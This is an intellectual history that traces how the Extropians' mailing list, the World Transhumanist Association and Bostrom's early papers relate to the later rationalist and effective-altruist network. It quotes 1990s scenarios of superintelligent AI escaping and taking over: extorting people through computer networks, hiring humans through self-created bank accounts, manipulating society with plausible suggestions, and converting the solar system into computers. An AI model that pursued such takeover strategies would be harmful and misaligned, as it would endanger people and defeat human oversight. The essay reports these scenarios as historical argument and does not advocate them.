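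Another weakness of the argument is that founders always come before what they found. Sandberg counts the start of Overcoming Bias among the Future of Humanity Institute's outreach work. If that is right, the institute had to exist before the blog did, so its earlier date is not evidence that it was separate from the movement. At most, the argument can show that the institute was outside the rationalist movement when it opened in 2005, not that it was still outside a year later.

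### How the movements overlapped from 2009 to 2013

At first the two movements knew little of each other. A reader of *When Did EA Start?* points out that in early 2009 Anna Salamon, a LessWrong user, wrote a comment explaining GiveWell to Yudkowsky. GiveWell was two years old by then, but Yudkowsky, the rationalists' best-known writer, was apparently unfamiliar with it.

The best record of early contact is GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (June 2010). Karnofsky wrote it because several GiveWell followers had asked whether they should give to the Singularity Institute. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He liked the rationalists for thinking critically about how to do as much good as possible, and said that their values "overlap strongly with ours". But he did not think the institute was a good place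 to donate.

Karnofsky also said that he knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with the institute's president, Michael Vassar. Both blogs are inside the network wherever its edge is drawn, so his concern about AI in 2010 cannot count as independent of it, although his doubts about the institute were plainly his own.

He defended them in the comments against Nick Beckstead, one of the seventeen people who voted on the Oxford charity's name the following year. Karnofsky was wary of what he called Pascal's mugging, in which someone persuades you to pay by telling a story with huge stakes and no serious evidence.

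Beckstead answered with a comparison to voting. A voter in some American swing states has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody calls voting there a mugging. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive, and Beckstead thought that was worth more than a good election result. An effort with a one in ten million chance of making that cut would lower the risk by one in a billion, which would save seven lives on average. He found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do that much.

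Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not bother him, and that he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. But he could not put the institute's chance of success above any threshold. He also complained that most arguments for working on existential risk sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the present day, the project or the people running it.

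In this exchange, two people from the charitable side discussed extinction seriously before their movement had a name. They shared an audience with the rationalists, but that did not make them agree. GiveWell questioned the institute again in February 2011 and asked whether it would expand with substantially more money. The institute replied that it had no immediate plans for more funding, according to notes from GiveWell (2011). In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he still held the views in his original post.

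Elsewhere the movements were mixing more freely. Kaufman describes a LessWrong contest in December 2010 for the best explanation of efficient charity, which the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander won. MacAskill recalls that when the Oxford group chose its name a year later, one organiser preferred "Rational Altruism", and GiveWell kept using that phrase for a while afterwards. A commenter on MacAskill's history claims that many of the Oxford people, including Ord, had read LessWrong. That is believable, but reading a blog is weak evidence of belonging to the rationalist movement.

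When effective altruists held their first summit in the summer of 2013, the long-term future was one of its main themes, alongside global poverty and animal welfare. Funding came later. Taillandier and colleagues date the change to 2015, when Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, reversed Karnofsky's earlier judgement of both AI safety and Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky said an open letter on AI and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had helped change his mind.

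## Were the Extropians part of the network?

The rationalist and effective-altruist movements began well after the Extropians. But three people who later shaped them, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, were already arguing with one another on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. Most Extropians are much less famous, and their views on AI and where they went afterwards matter at least as much in deciding whether the group belongs to the network.

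### From a magazine to a mailing list

The word "extropy" is a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More and Morrow's magazine *Extropy* ran from 1988 to 1996, according to Deku-shrub, a transhumanist who has pieced together most of the early publications. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the two men founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and it ran a series of conferences. The fifth, Extro-5, was due in 2001. In 2006, the year the rationalists got their first blog, the board closed the institute, saying that its mission was essentially complete.

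More listed the Extropians' principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Dynamic optimism meant expecting a better future and working to bring it about. Spontaneous order, an idea associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the order that arises when people deal freely with one another without central direction. More had radical views on this. Under his earlier name, Max T. O'Connor, he coined the term "Deep Anarchy", as Mann (2000) told prospective subscribers in *Deep Anarchy List*. He also complained that ordinary anarchists rarely question whether the state they want to abolish exists. He later moved away from libertarianism and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control and favours spreading power widely.

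Bostrom thinks the mailing list was perhaps more important than the conferences, and says many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. It also lasted longest. After technical trouble, its members moved to a new platform, where they still post. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) introduces a searchable copy of the old archive, which holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day.

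The list began in 1991, but the surviving messages start in 1996. In *Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) reports an older member's explanation that the list had once been for paying members only, that they were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early years. A historian who finds an argument in the archive therefore cannot show that it was new to the list at the time.

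### Who counted as an Extropian?

The people on the list saw themselves as a group but disagreed about who belonged to it. In October 1997 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, wrote that extropians differ from other transhumanists in also believing in something like anarcho-capitalism, a society in which markets replace the state. Max More called this misleading. He held that the Extropian Principles alone define an extropian, and that they express attitudes and values and had never included libertarianism as a defining idea. He added, however, that nobody could uphold spontaneous order while wanting an all-powerful state to run everything.

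In *History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, dated 31 October, Bostrom (1997) apologised and withdrew his definition, but he was not fully convinced. He had the impression that several people had scolded a list member for questioning libertarianism. He asked More whether someone could be an extropian if they supported a worldwide dictatorship because they thought nothing else could prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth.

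The question was well chosen because people have to decide whether preventing extinction matters more to them than political freedom. Someone who thinks it does has to seriously consider accepting the dictator. That ranking later became central to Bostrom's work on existential risk, and More's principles do not obviously allow it.

They also disagreed about religion. Max More expected Christian, Islamic and Mormon versions of transhumanism to appear as the ideas spread. Bostrom wanted to define transhumanism to exclude these, because he needed a general term for people "who think *like us*", whether or not they were extropians. This group was wider than More's movement but still excluded most people who hope to transcend human limits. Neither man proposed that people had to worry about AI to belong.

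Bostrom recalls in his later history that the list and conferences were also a meeting place for people who were "not necessarily joiners". Hanson has described himself in nearly the same words. Bostrom names him, along with Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko and Hal Finney, among the more thoughtful regulars in the transhumanist milieu of the time. Posting to the Extropians' list therefore did not make someone an Extropian, which weakens any argument that draws conclusions about the whole movement from the list's famous names.

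### Where the regulars went

Six regulars have a good claim to connect the list with the later network.

| Regular | On the Extropians' list | Later place in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | By 1998 | Singularity Institute, SL4, Overcoming Bias, LessWrong |
| Robin Hanson | From 1991 | Overcoming Bias; research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Nick Bostrom | By 1996 | Founder of the Future of Humanity Institute; adviser to the Singularity Institute |
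| Anders Sandberg | By 1996 | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Hal Finney | By the mid-1990s | Part of the circle around SL4, according to one member |
| Wei Dai | 1997 to 2003 | SL4 from 2002, LessWrong from 2009 |

*Timeline of the rationality community* reports that Bostrom is also listed as a contributor on one of the earliest saved copies of Overcoming Bias. The dates given for Dai come from *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which lists posts by him on at least one of these successive forums in every period from 1997 to the present.

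Six people out of 2,000 is 0.3%. Even if ten times as many posters ended up in the network, they would be only 3%. Their share of the messages must be considerably higher, because regulars wrote far more than the average of 65 messages each, and the 2,000 include people who posted once and left. But the numbers do not support the idea that the Extropians as a body became the rationalists.

In 2010 Dai was running a separate list about the theory that all possible universes exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told its members that he now spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong. The Singularity Institute had invited him to a small workshop, where he discovered that many of its people had followed his list for years. All three authors he had cited when he founded the list, including Bostrom, also had ties to the institute or its events. Dai attributed this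 to a strong correlation between interest in the two sets of ideas, and did not describe his own path as recruitment. If he was right, the same people would have kept meeting even without the Extropians, although the Extropians' list certainly made it easier.

Brian Atkins, a founder of the Singularity Institute, belonged to both groups at once. In April 2001 he complained in *To my fellow Extropians* (Atkins 2001) that few real Extropians were left on the list, and asked those who remained to educate the newcomers and trolls. He said that he supported the Extropy Institute and did not want visitors from its coming conference to find the list in such a mess. He signed the message as director of the Singularity Institute.

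### Dangerous AI in the summer of 1996

The best evidence for putting the Extropians inside the network is *Thinking about the future*, a discussion from August and September 1996 that began to focus on whether people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. Peter Voss hoped for breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarted everyone, because its makers would then have a chance of giving it purposes they shared. Sandberg (1996) answered in *Controlling AI* that an AI flexible enough to be useful would probably change any goals assigned to it in advance. He preferred another of Voss's ideas, developing AI first as an extension of human minds. People would then enter the future as an old but indispensable part of a larger system, like the brainstem.

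More, the movement's founder, wanted precautions. He thought superintelligence might well arrive before good robots and would then still need people for physical work. But it could run on the computer networks people depend on and use that position to extort them, so he thought it important for researchers to attend to the values and motivations they build in. Sandberg (1996) agreed, though he expected values to be hard to code, and liked the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea of raising an AI like a child.

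Dan Clemmensen took the argument further than any of them. On 30 August, Clemmensen (1996) wrote that a superintelligence might destroy humanity as a side effect, without wishing to. To compute faster, for example, it might turn all the mass in the solar system, including the Sun, into computers. It would need human help at first, but it could hire people by letter or telephone and pay them from bank accounts it had set up. Within days or weeks it would have its own tools and no longer need people.

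Eric Watt Forste objected that such a machine would learn more by cooperating with human researchers than by eating them. In *The SI That Ate Chicago* (1996), Clemmensen accepted this for the early stages, but argued that the machine would later be able to work out anything faster than it could learn it from a person. He added that a machine with some other goal would still try to become more intelligent, because greater intelligence makes most goals easier to reach. AI safety researchers now call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence, and it is one of their main reasons for expecting trouble from machines that aren't hostile to people.

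Four messages sent within six hours on 3 September contain much of the dispute that Hanson and Yudkowsky had on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Bostrom (1996) began by writing that people could switch off a moderately clever AI that misbehaved in a laboratory. But an AI a million times faster than a human brain might steer a whole society towards disaster through suggestions that each seemed perfectly reasonable. If there were only one such machine and it was malicious, he thought it could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

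Hanson (1996) conceded that everyone would be at the mercy of one hostile super-AI if the rest of the world were far behind. But he expected that no AI would get very far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. Clemmensen thought Bostrom's estimate was much too slow, because an AI that could add to its own intelligence would need only weeks. He thought such an AI would probably destroy humanity by accident unless it actively wanted to preserve it. He hoped it would develop a morality and was trying to work out how transhumanists could help. Forste (1996) recommended Hayek's later works.

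Forste's advice shows how the list's politics affected even its discussions of catastrophe. Hanson's answer also relied on rival powers keeping each other in check. Clemmensen, who had just described how superintelligence could kill everyone, still wanted people to build it quickly. He considered it the fastest route to nanotechnology and to copying human minds into computers, and predicted that work on better software tools would bring about the Singularity within ten years. People on the list were making the extinction argument in 1996, but they did not conclude from it that people should slow down.

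It is harder to say how typical the discussion was. To show how good the list had once been, Atkins picked 26 subject lines from early in the 1996 archive, and four of them come from this exchange. But *Extropians By Subject*, a complete index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages on genetically modified crops, gun laws, life extension, intellectual property, whether Yudkowsky should change his name, and much else. None of the subjects listed is clearly about dangerous AI. Subject lines are only a rough guide to what members discussed, but they suggest that AI risk was an occasional topic for the Extropians and not what held them together.

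### Yudkowsky in a hurry

Yudkowsky was among the list's keenest advocates of superintelligence in the late 1990s. When someone proposed in September 1998 to create it by gradually enhancing humans rather than by building AIs, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* replied that this would be far too slow. In January 1999 another poster argued that a sane AI would threaten humanity more than an insane one, because human cultures are insane. Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Singularity: Just Say No!* that if things were really that bad, he would side with the AIs.

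Yudkowsky took the risk of extinction seriously. In March, den Otter (1999) quoted a message in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. But the danger he had in mind was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015. He thought the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself was 2020, about five years too late, so he wanted some kind of transhuman intelligence as soon as possible, before the war.

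Den Otter replied that a rational person would do almost anything to hold back the Singularity until he himself could transcend, whereas Yudkowsky thought people were in no position to be choosy. The disagreement resembles the present one over pausing AI, with Yudkowsky on the opposite side from the one he takes now, but den Otter's reasons were not those of a modern campaigner for a pause. When Yudkowsky wrote that everyone was dead without transhuman intelligence, den Otter answered that this was not true of all of them, and started planning an escape by spacecraft.

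Yudkowsky did see a risk in how the first superintelligence began. On the same day he wrote that some early transhuman might run amok, and that this applied to the choice of whether a human or an AI should come first. He also thought sufficiently intelligent minds might all reach the same truths wherever they started, which would make their original goals matter much less.

Bostrom (1999), in *Posthuman mind control*, had argued against a related idea a month earlier. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences would probably have no goals, because goals were a leftover from the way human minds happen to work. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means acting for a purpose, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals. It need not have emotions, since a military commander can feel nothing and still aim to defeat the enemy. Clemmensen's argument about AI risk depends on advanced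 machines having goals, because his machine destroys humanity while pursuing a goal that leaves humanity out.

Yudkowsky changed his mind within a few years. He may have learned the case for danger on the list, where others had made it. Bostrom's reply is good evidence that Yudkowsky encountered one of the premises of that case there, at a time when he rejected it. The reply does not show that Bostrom persuaded him. By the time he changed his mind, Yudkowsky was also trying to design an AI himself, which could have led him to the problem separately.

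### The move to SL4

In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced a new mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In its charter he called the Extropians' list its original parent, "as much as anything". He admired the older list's futurism but repeated three complaints about it: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. He would approve each subscriber to the new list himself. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, and because Singularitarians had more brains than money, he was willing to accept less dedication from a millionaire.

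The charter also excluded subjects including philosophy, ethics and whether a given future is desirable in principle. Anyone who wanted to discuss these was to go back to the Extropians. In 1999, then, the Extropians' list was more open to asking whether superintelligence would be a good thing than the group closer to the future Singularity Institute, which had ruled the question off-topic.

The first message on a successor list, SL4, is dated 6 February 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked future technologies by how much they would shock people. The list was meant to let people discuss the most extreme possibilities, such as superintelligence, without having to explain the basics to newcomers. Yudkowsky later described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list.

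An early subscriber describes what followed in *My recollection of how this all got started*, posted on LessWrong. Members often debated whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the subscriber. The post doesn't date this, but it probably doesn't describe SL4's first months, given what Yudkowsky was writing in 1999. The subscriber had come from the Extropians' list and went on to Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the rationalist group houses of Berkeley, then accepted the label "effective altruist" after that movement took up AI safety. This is an unusually clear case of one person passing through every stage, but the subscriber's worry about AI came from Yudkowsky on SL4, not from the Extropians.

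The split was friendly. When SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) thanked the Extropy Institute for lending its server. Clemmensen also joined SL4, where he mentioned in January 2002 that he had lost his first paper on the Singularity, from April 1996. Broderick (2002) had kept a copy and posted it in *Paths to the Singularity*, so at least one Extropian text from 1996 reached the new list intact.

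### Member or ancestor?

Those who would include the Extropians can argue that the conversation never stopped. Hanson told Bostrom in 1996 that competing AIs would keep each other in check, and in 2008 he was still arguing with Yudkowsky about whether one AI could get far ahead. Starting the network in 2000 or 2006 would split an argument that the same few people were having before and after, which is a serious problem for tracing how an idea spread. A historian who ignored the Extropians' list might treat Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns as separate discoveries, although the two men had argued about the goals of superintelligent machines in 1999.

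But this case works for only a handful of the Extropians. Most had other interests, and their principles called for progress in every technology at once. *The Extropian Creed*, a hostile portrait the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in September 2000, describes them as wanting to get rid of governments, moral rules and eventually humanity itself. It is a caricature, and More's request that builders attend to a machine's values does not fit it. But Goertzel was right that impatience was much more typical of them than alarm. The division between those two attitudes has lasted. When More, Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More (a former president of the Extropy Institute) and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI for Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, published in January 2026, Yudkowsky warned of extinction while others stressed the risk of not building superintelligence.

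The political difference matters less, because libertarians and their opponents can pass concerns to one another, as Bostrom's exchanges with More show. More also later dropped the libertarian wording.

The Extropians as a movement are better described as an ancestor of the network than as part of it. They have a strong link by descent, because their mailing list supplied the network with several of its most important people and an early version of its main argument. But most Extropians did not share the alarm about AI, so the link by belief is weak. They also had their own label, principles and institute, so neither how they described themselves nor the posts they held would place them in the later network. Participation ties some of them to it, perhaps a few dozen regulars at most, and these people are better counted individually, from the date each joined SL4, the Singularity Institute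 or a later body.

The word "ancestor" fits the Extropians best in the 1990s, before the later network existed and could pass ideas back to them. Between 2000 and 2006, some ideas did come back. Atkins and Yudkowsky kept posting to the Extropians' list while they ran the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky used the list to announce the institute's appeals for money. The two groups overlapped during those years, though the Extropy Institute never adopted the Singularity Institute's cause.

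This choice changes Clemmensen's status more than anyone else's. He described extinction by side effect in August 1996, four years before the Singularity Institute existed. He was inside the network from the start if the Extropians were members, but if they were ancestors, he had the worry first and joined later through SL4.

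## Was the World Transhumanist Association part of the network?

Bostrom started the World Transhumanist Association, for transhumanists of every political kind, three months after he apologised to Max More for how he had defined an extropian. *Announcement* (Bostrom 1998) introduced it to the Extropians' list on 2 February, when he still needed volunteers to build its web pages and design a logo. Membership was free. He aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline", and promised a journal, conferences and efforts to tell the public about the benefits "but also the risks" of the technologies transhumanists hoped for.

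Hughes's paper for IEET dates the World Transhumanist Association's founding to 1997, but that is probably when the planning began, since Bostrom mentioned earlier discussions in his announcement. His co-founder, David Pearce, was already close enough to him to host Bostrom's home page on his own website. The association grew from 275 members in October 1998 to 466 the following February, according to Bostrom's *WTA Update 3* (1999). Many had written on their membership forms that they were eager to help if someone told them how.

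### A respectable transhumanism

Bostrom and Pearce wanted to free transhumanism from what Bostrom later called the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier gatherings, but they still worked with people already in the movement. In April 1998, Bostrom told the Extropians that a provisional version of the association's first founding document, the Transhumanist Declaration, was online (Bostrom 1998, *Transhumanist Declaration*). *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues 1998) has 22 authors, including More, Morrow, Natasha Vita-More and den Otter, who had planned to escape the Singularity by spacecraft, but not Yudkowsky or Hanson. The Extropians' first reaction to the association was tense, by Hughes's account, but the Extropy Institute had formally affiliated with it by early 2002.

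The second founding document was the Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom (1999), in *The FAQ is completed!*, reported that it had grown to more than 15,000 words and that at least 50 people had contributed. Its politics clearly differed from those of the early Extropy magazine. The FAQ answered the worry that only the rich could afford enhancements by saying that a society that found this unacceptable could redistribute wealth through taxes and even cover genetic enhancement under social security.

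### Dangerous machines in the founding documents

The two documents differ on whether AI risk was one of the association's concerns. In an early text of the Declaration, which IEET reproduces, the signatories wrote that it would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" kept people from the benefits of technology, or if intelligent life went extinct in "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". They mentioned artificial intellects twice, first as minds with limits that technology could remove and then as beings whose well-being matters, but not as a threat.

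In July, Bostrom (1998) posted a draft *FAQ* that listed marvels such as lifelong happiness, then raised the possibility that intelligent life would go extinct. In August he drafted an answer about superintelligence, and wrote that the "big question" was how to make its arrival more likely to benefit humans than to harm them. He thought that AI researchers could not answer this alone, and that economists, military strategists, politicians and science-fiction writers would have to help with what might be the most important task humans ever face.

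The finished FAQ included a proposal to make tolerance and "respect for human well-being" core elements of the machines' programming. Within a day Yudkowsky had asked Bostrom to add that some people thought this would be a "hideous mistake". Yudkowsky expected intelligent minds to find their own goals, so he did not want anyone to build safeguards into the first such minds. Bostrom replied that if there is an objective morality, a superintelligence with an unfettered intellect should discover it and change its values accordingly, so Yudkowsky had no reason to object if its makers started it off with respect for human rights. Bostrom wanted cruder safeguards for simpler machines. A cleaning robot, for example, could shut itself down when it heard a human cry of distress.

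Another participant, Billy Brown, argued that if posthumans ever adopted a morality we disliked, it would be because our own values naturally led there. He asked whether anyone had a right to expect more than that. Bostrom replied that it depended on how the machines turned out. People would have a right to expect more, he said, if selection pressures produced selfish AIs that were indifferent to human welfare, annihilated humanity and took its resources.

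Bostrom was less alarmed in 1999 than this makes him sound. He thought confinement or close monitoring would be enough for AIs at about the human level. He also thought the makers of a superintelligence could easily avoid unintended consequences by making it want to interpret its values as they had meant them. Many AI safety researchers would now say that making a machine want this is the hard part.

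Still, the association's FAQ treated the values of superintelligent machines as a safety problem, despite Yudkowsky's objections, more than a year before he founded the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky's ideas later influenced the association too. It thanked him for his substantive comments in version 2.0 of the FAQ, and in version 2.1 Bostrom (2003) referred readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

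By then Bostrom was warning explicitly that a superintelligence with goals "amounting to indifference or hostility to human welfare" could cause human extinction, and that one serving only its makers would also be a catastrophe. He thought the builders of a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternatives. He also thought it unduly optimistic to put the total risk of existential disaster, from all causes, below 20%.

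The document also gives reasons to hurry. Bostrom argued that superintelligence should preferably come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help reduce the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round. He calculated that delaying life extension by a week would mean a million avoidable deaths. Only three of the document's 36 questions are mainly about danger, so it was not a campaign against AI risk.

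Bostrom also made a case much like the Singularity Institute's appeals to donors in 2002. He suggested that joining the transhumanist project might be the most efficient way to improve the world, because the stakes were enormous and so few people were working on it that one more could make a significant difference.

Most members probably did not share Bostrom's priorities. In August 1999 he told other transhumanists that anticipating and averting threats ought to be half of transhumanism, and that they were still some way short of that. In his 2005 history he called existential risk a central preoccupation of "some transhumanists" and named Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself as examples.

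### Was the concern about risk sincere?

Gleiberman describes the association, IEET and the Future of Humanity Institute as ways of making transhumanism acceptable to academics and policymakers. In her view, transhumanists talked about safety partly as inoculation, admitting their project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack.

In his message on finishing the FAQ, Bostrom advised transhumanists to adopt any good point their opponents made, because they would then have "one vulnerable spot less in future encounters".

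But six months later Bostrom argued against treating risk as a matter of image. Sandberg had proposed publishing more studies of the pros and cons of transhumanist ideas, so that people would not think transhumanists were naive technophiles. Bostrom answered that the real reason to publish them was the actual dangers. He wanted to separate true threats, such as "malicious AI", from things he thought the public worried about too much, such as cloning and genetically modified food. He saw that candour about risk would help the movement, but he had already told the Extropians in 1996, before there was an association with a reputation to protect, that a malicious superintelligence could annihilate humanity.

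### James Hughes and the turn to politics

The association began to organize formally in November 2001. Its members elected a board with Bostrom as chair, and it soon incorporated in Connecticut, where Hughes taught health policy at Trinity College. By March 2002 it had about 1,500 basic members.

Hughes wanted transhumanists to move to the left. In January 2002 he invited the Extropians to comment on his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism*, after More and Vita-More had helped him correct some factual errors. The essay traced the Extropians' movement to "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture". He argued that people committed only to individual liberty could not win mass support or answer public fears about whether new technologies would be safe and fairly shared. Gleiberman quotes him as saying that transhumanists had to accept government action to make these technologies "safe,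 effective, and equitably distributed". Sandberg called the essay important but did not agree with it.

In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), Hughes began with the two usual dimensions of politics, economic and cultural. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he treated views on changing the human body as a third dimension and combined support for such changes with social-democratic economics. By 2009 he preferred the word "technoprogressive", as he explained in an interview with IEET.

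When he called for safety, he was mostly answering critics of cloning, stem-cell research and genetically modified crops, though his words can sound like early calls for AI safety. He was also wary of the Singularity. He granted that believers could point to measurable trends, but he compared their hopes to the Rapture and thought the idea appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action.

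Bostrom and Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2004, and by 2006 Hughes was executive director of both the institute and the association. In May 2006 the institute held a conference at Stanford on human enhancement and human rights. It began four programmes that year, including one on threats to the future of civilisation, but later dropped all four to concentrate on policy for enhancement and other emerging technologies. Hughes therefore worked closely with Bostrom, but his career was in bioethics and democratic politics, not in the rationalist blogs or the charities of effective altruism.

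In March 2009 the board of the association, by then called Humanity+, adopted a revised Declaration, which now recognised "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies". The Mormon Transhumanist Association also publishes this wording, under the title *Transhumanist Declaration on Human Potential*. "Misuse" suggests people doing harm with their tools, so it is a rather poor description of a machine that pursues its own goals. Bostrom and Pearce set up the association as an alternative to the Extropians, but its executive director is now Vita-More, one of the best-known Extropians.

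### David Pearce, a founder with another cause

Pearce is harder to place than Hughes. He is a utilitarian who wants people to use technology to abolish suffering, and he has written that ethical problems "frequently have technical solutions", a line Gleiberman quotes. Hughes presumed that Pearce was behind the Declaration's last point, which supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and artificial minds. This moral concern is for the machines' own sake and is unrelated to the risk of machines taking control from people.

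Gleiberman nevertheless traces effective altruism partly to Pearce. She says that an online subculture formed in the mid-2000s around Pearce, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey, and that the founders of effective altruism came from it. That account may be too simple, because the movement also grew out of GiveWell and Ord's interest in global poverty. But Pearce's aim is close to one of the movement's own, since effective altruists have worked on animal suffering from early on.

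Pearce shares enough beliefs with effective altruists to have a fair claim to belong to the movement, or at least to be one of its forerunners. The case for including him in a circle of people worried about AI is much weaker. He contributed to the FAQ, in which Bostrom raised the danger of superintelligence, but more than fifty people commented on that document, and helping with it is poor evidence of what any of them feared most. Counting Pearce as a member of the network from 1998 would add a founder of the World Transhumanist Association who is not known to have been alarmed about AI at the time.

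### The association and its parts

The association as a whole does poorly on the tests for membership in the network. Joining was free, so the 3,000 people who eventually signed up are weak evidence of participation. Its members called themselves transhumanists, and in February 2002 they formally voted to exclude neo-Nazi eugenicists, UFO cults and the Raelians (a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humans). Members did not have to hold any view about AI. The association does better than the Extropy Institute on shared belief, because Bostrom wrote in its FAQ that transhumanists recognise a moral duty to reduce existential risks, although he was largely speaking for himself and a few others.

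Of the 22 people who wrote the Declaration, Bostrom and Sandberg have the clearest later ties to AI safety, through the Future of Humanity Institute. It is better to count them in the network as individuals, like the regulars on the Extropians' list, than to count the whole association.

The association's journal is more closely connected to the later network than its membership is. It began as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and had become the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* by the time it published *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which gave the network one of its main terms. Academic journals of the time published little on such subjects, and Bostrom could publish in this one partly because he had helped to create it. The association's promised conferences also gave scattered transhumanists a reason to meet, but they are much less visible in later work on AI than that paper is.

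Someone who draws the middle edge, which includes Bostrom's early papers, can reasonably call the association a host, because it gave Bostrom a journal and an audience while most of its members pursued longer lives, better brains or fairer access to both. On the narrow edge, the association is an ancestor of the network, since it came eight years before Overcoming Bias. It is part of the network only on the wide edge. Even then, a historian should look at who read the FAQ before looking at who joined, because anyone who first learned about the danger of superintelligence from the FAQ got the idea from Bostrom, whether or not they were a member.

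## Do Nick Bostrom's early papers belong inside?

The warnings about superintelligence in the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ came mainly from Bostrom, who was also writing papers on the subject. Four of those papers, published between 1998 and 2003, belong inside the network if the middle edge is used as its boundary, although Bostrom did not yet have an institute. The case for including them depends on what he argued, who helped him, where he published and who read the papers.

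### A forecast with a short warning

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) set out a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In August 1998 he posted nearly the same definition to the Extropians' list as a draft FAQ entry.

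Most of the paper is about computing power. Bostrom estimated that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and that each synapse carries about 100 signals a second of 5 bits each. Multiplying these gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had scaled up from the retina and got only 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain for programmers to imitate it. Human-level AIs would then help to build better AIs, so superintelligence would soon follow. (In 2008 he added that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.)

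Bostrom gives the danger one paragraph, in a passage on whether people will want to build such machines. In a version dated 10 December 1997, Bostrom (1997) expected political opposition because "superior artilects" might endanger the survival of the human species. "Artilect" was a favourite word of the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and Bostrom mentioned de Garis's prediction of a great war between people who want to build such machines and people who don't. He removed the prediction from the revised text and asked whether programmers could give superintelligences motives that guaranteed they would not harm people, which he called "a contentious topic". In both versions he thought people would probably build the machines even without a guarantee of safety.

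Bostrom singled out five people for thanks, and three of them, Finney, Hanson and Sandberg, were regulars on the Extropians' list. Yudkowsky is not among the five, nor is he in the references of the 1997 version. The paper is good evidence that Bostrom had noticed the danger by 1997, but it gives little reason to think this was his main concern.

### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, which he first circulated in 2001, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Car theft is a personal risk that the victim can endure. Genocide is local and terminal, while an existential risk is global and terminal.

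His definition includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, so it covers disasters that people survive. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly.
- In a "crunch", humans live on but can never become posthuman, meaning greatly enhanced in mind, body and lifespan.
- In a "shriek", posthumans exist but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
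- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

This list reflects Bostrom's transhumanism. If humanity stayed as it is forever, he would count that as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster. Someone who sees nothing wrong with staying human could share his fear of extinction but would have to reject part of his definition.

Superintelligence appears under two of the paper's headings, bangs and shrieks. Among the bangs it comes fourth in a rough ranking by probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we may be living in. Bostrom imagined a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Clemmensen had described almost the same thing on the Extropians' list in August 1996,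 four days before Bostrom's message there about malicious superintelligence. The shrieks include a badly programmed machine that takes over and carries out its faulty goals, and a small group that uses the first superintelligence to impose its values on everyone.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction, it is the worst case of every option, and under maximin people might as well just enjoy themselves. Under Maxipok, people would instead compare the probabilities of an okay outcome, and so prefer a policy with an 80% chance of a merely decent future to one with a 79%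 chance of a splendid one.

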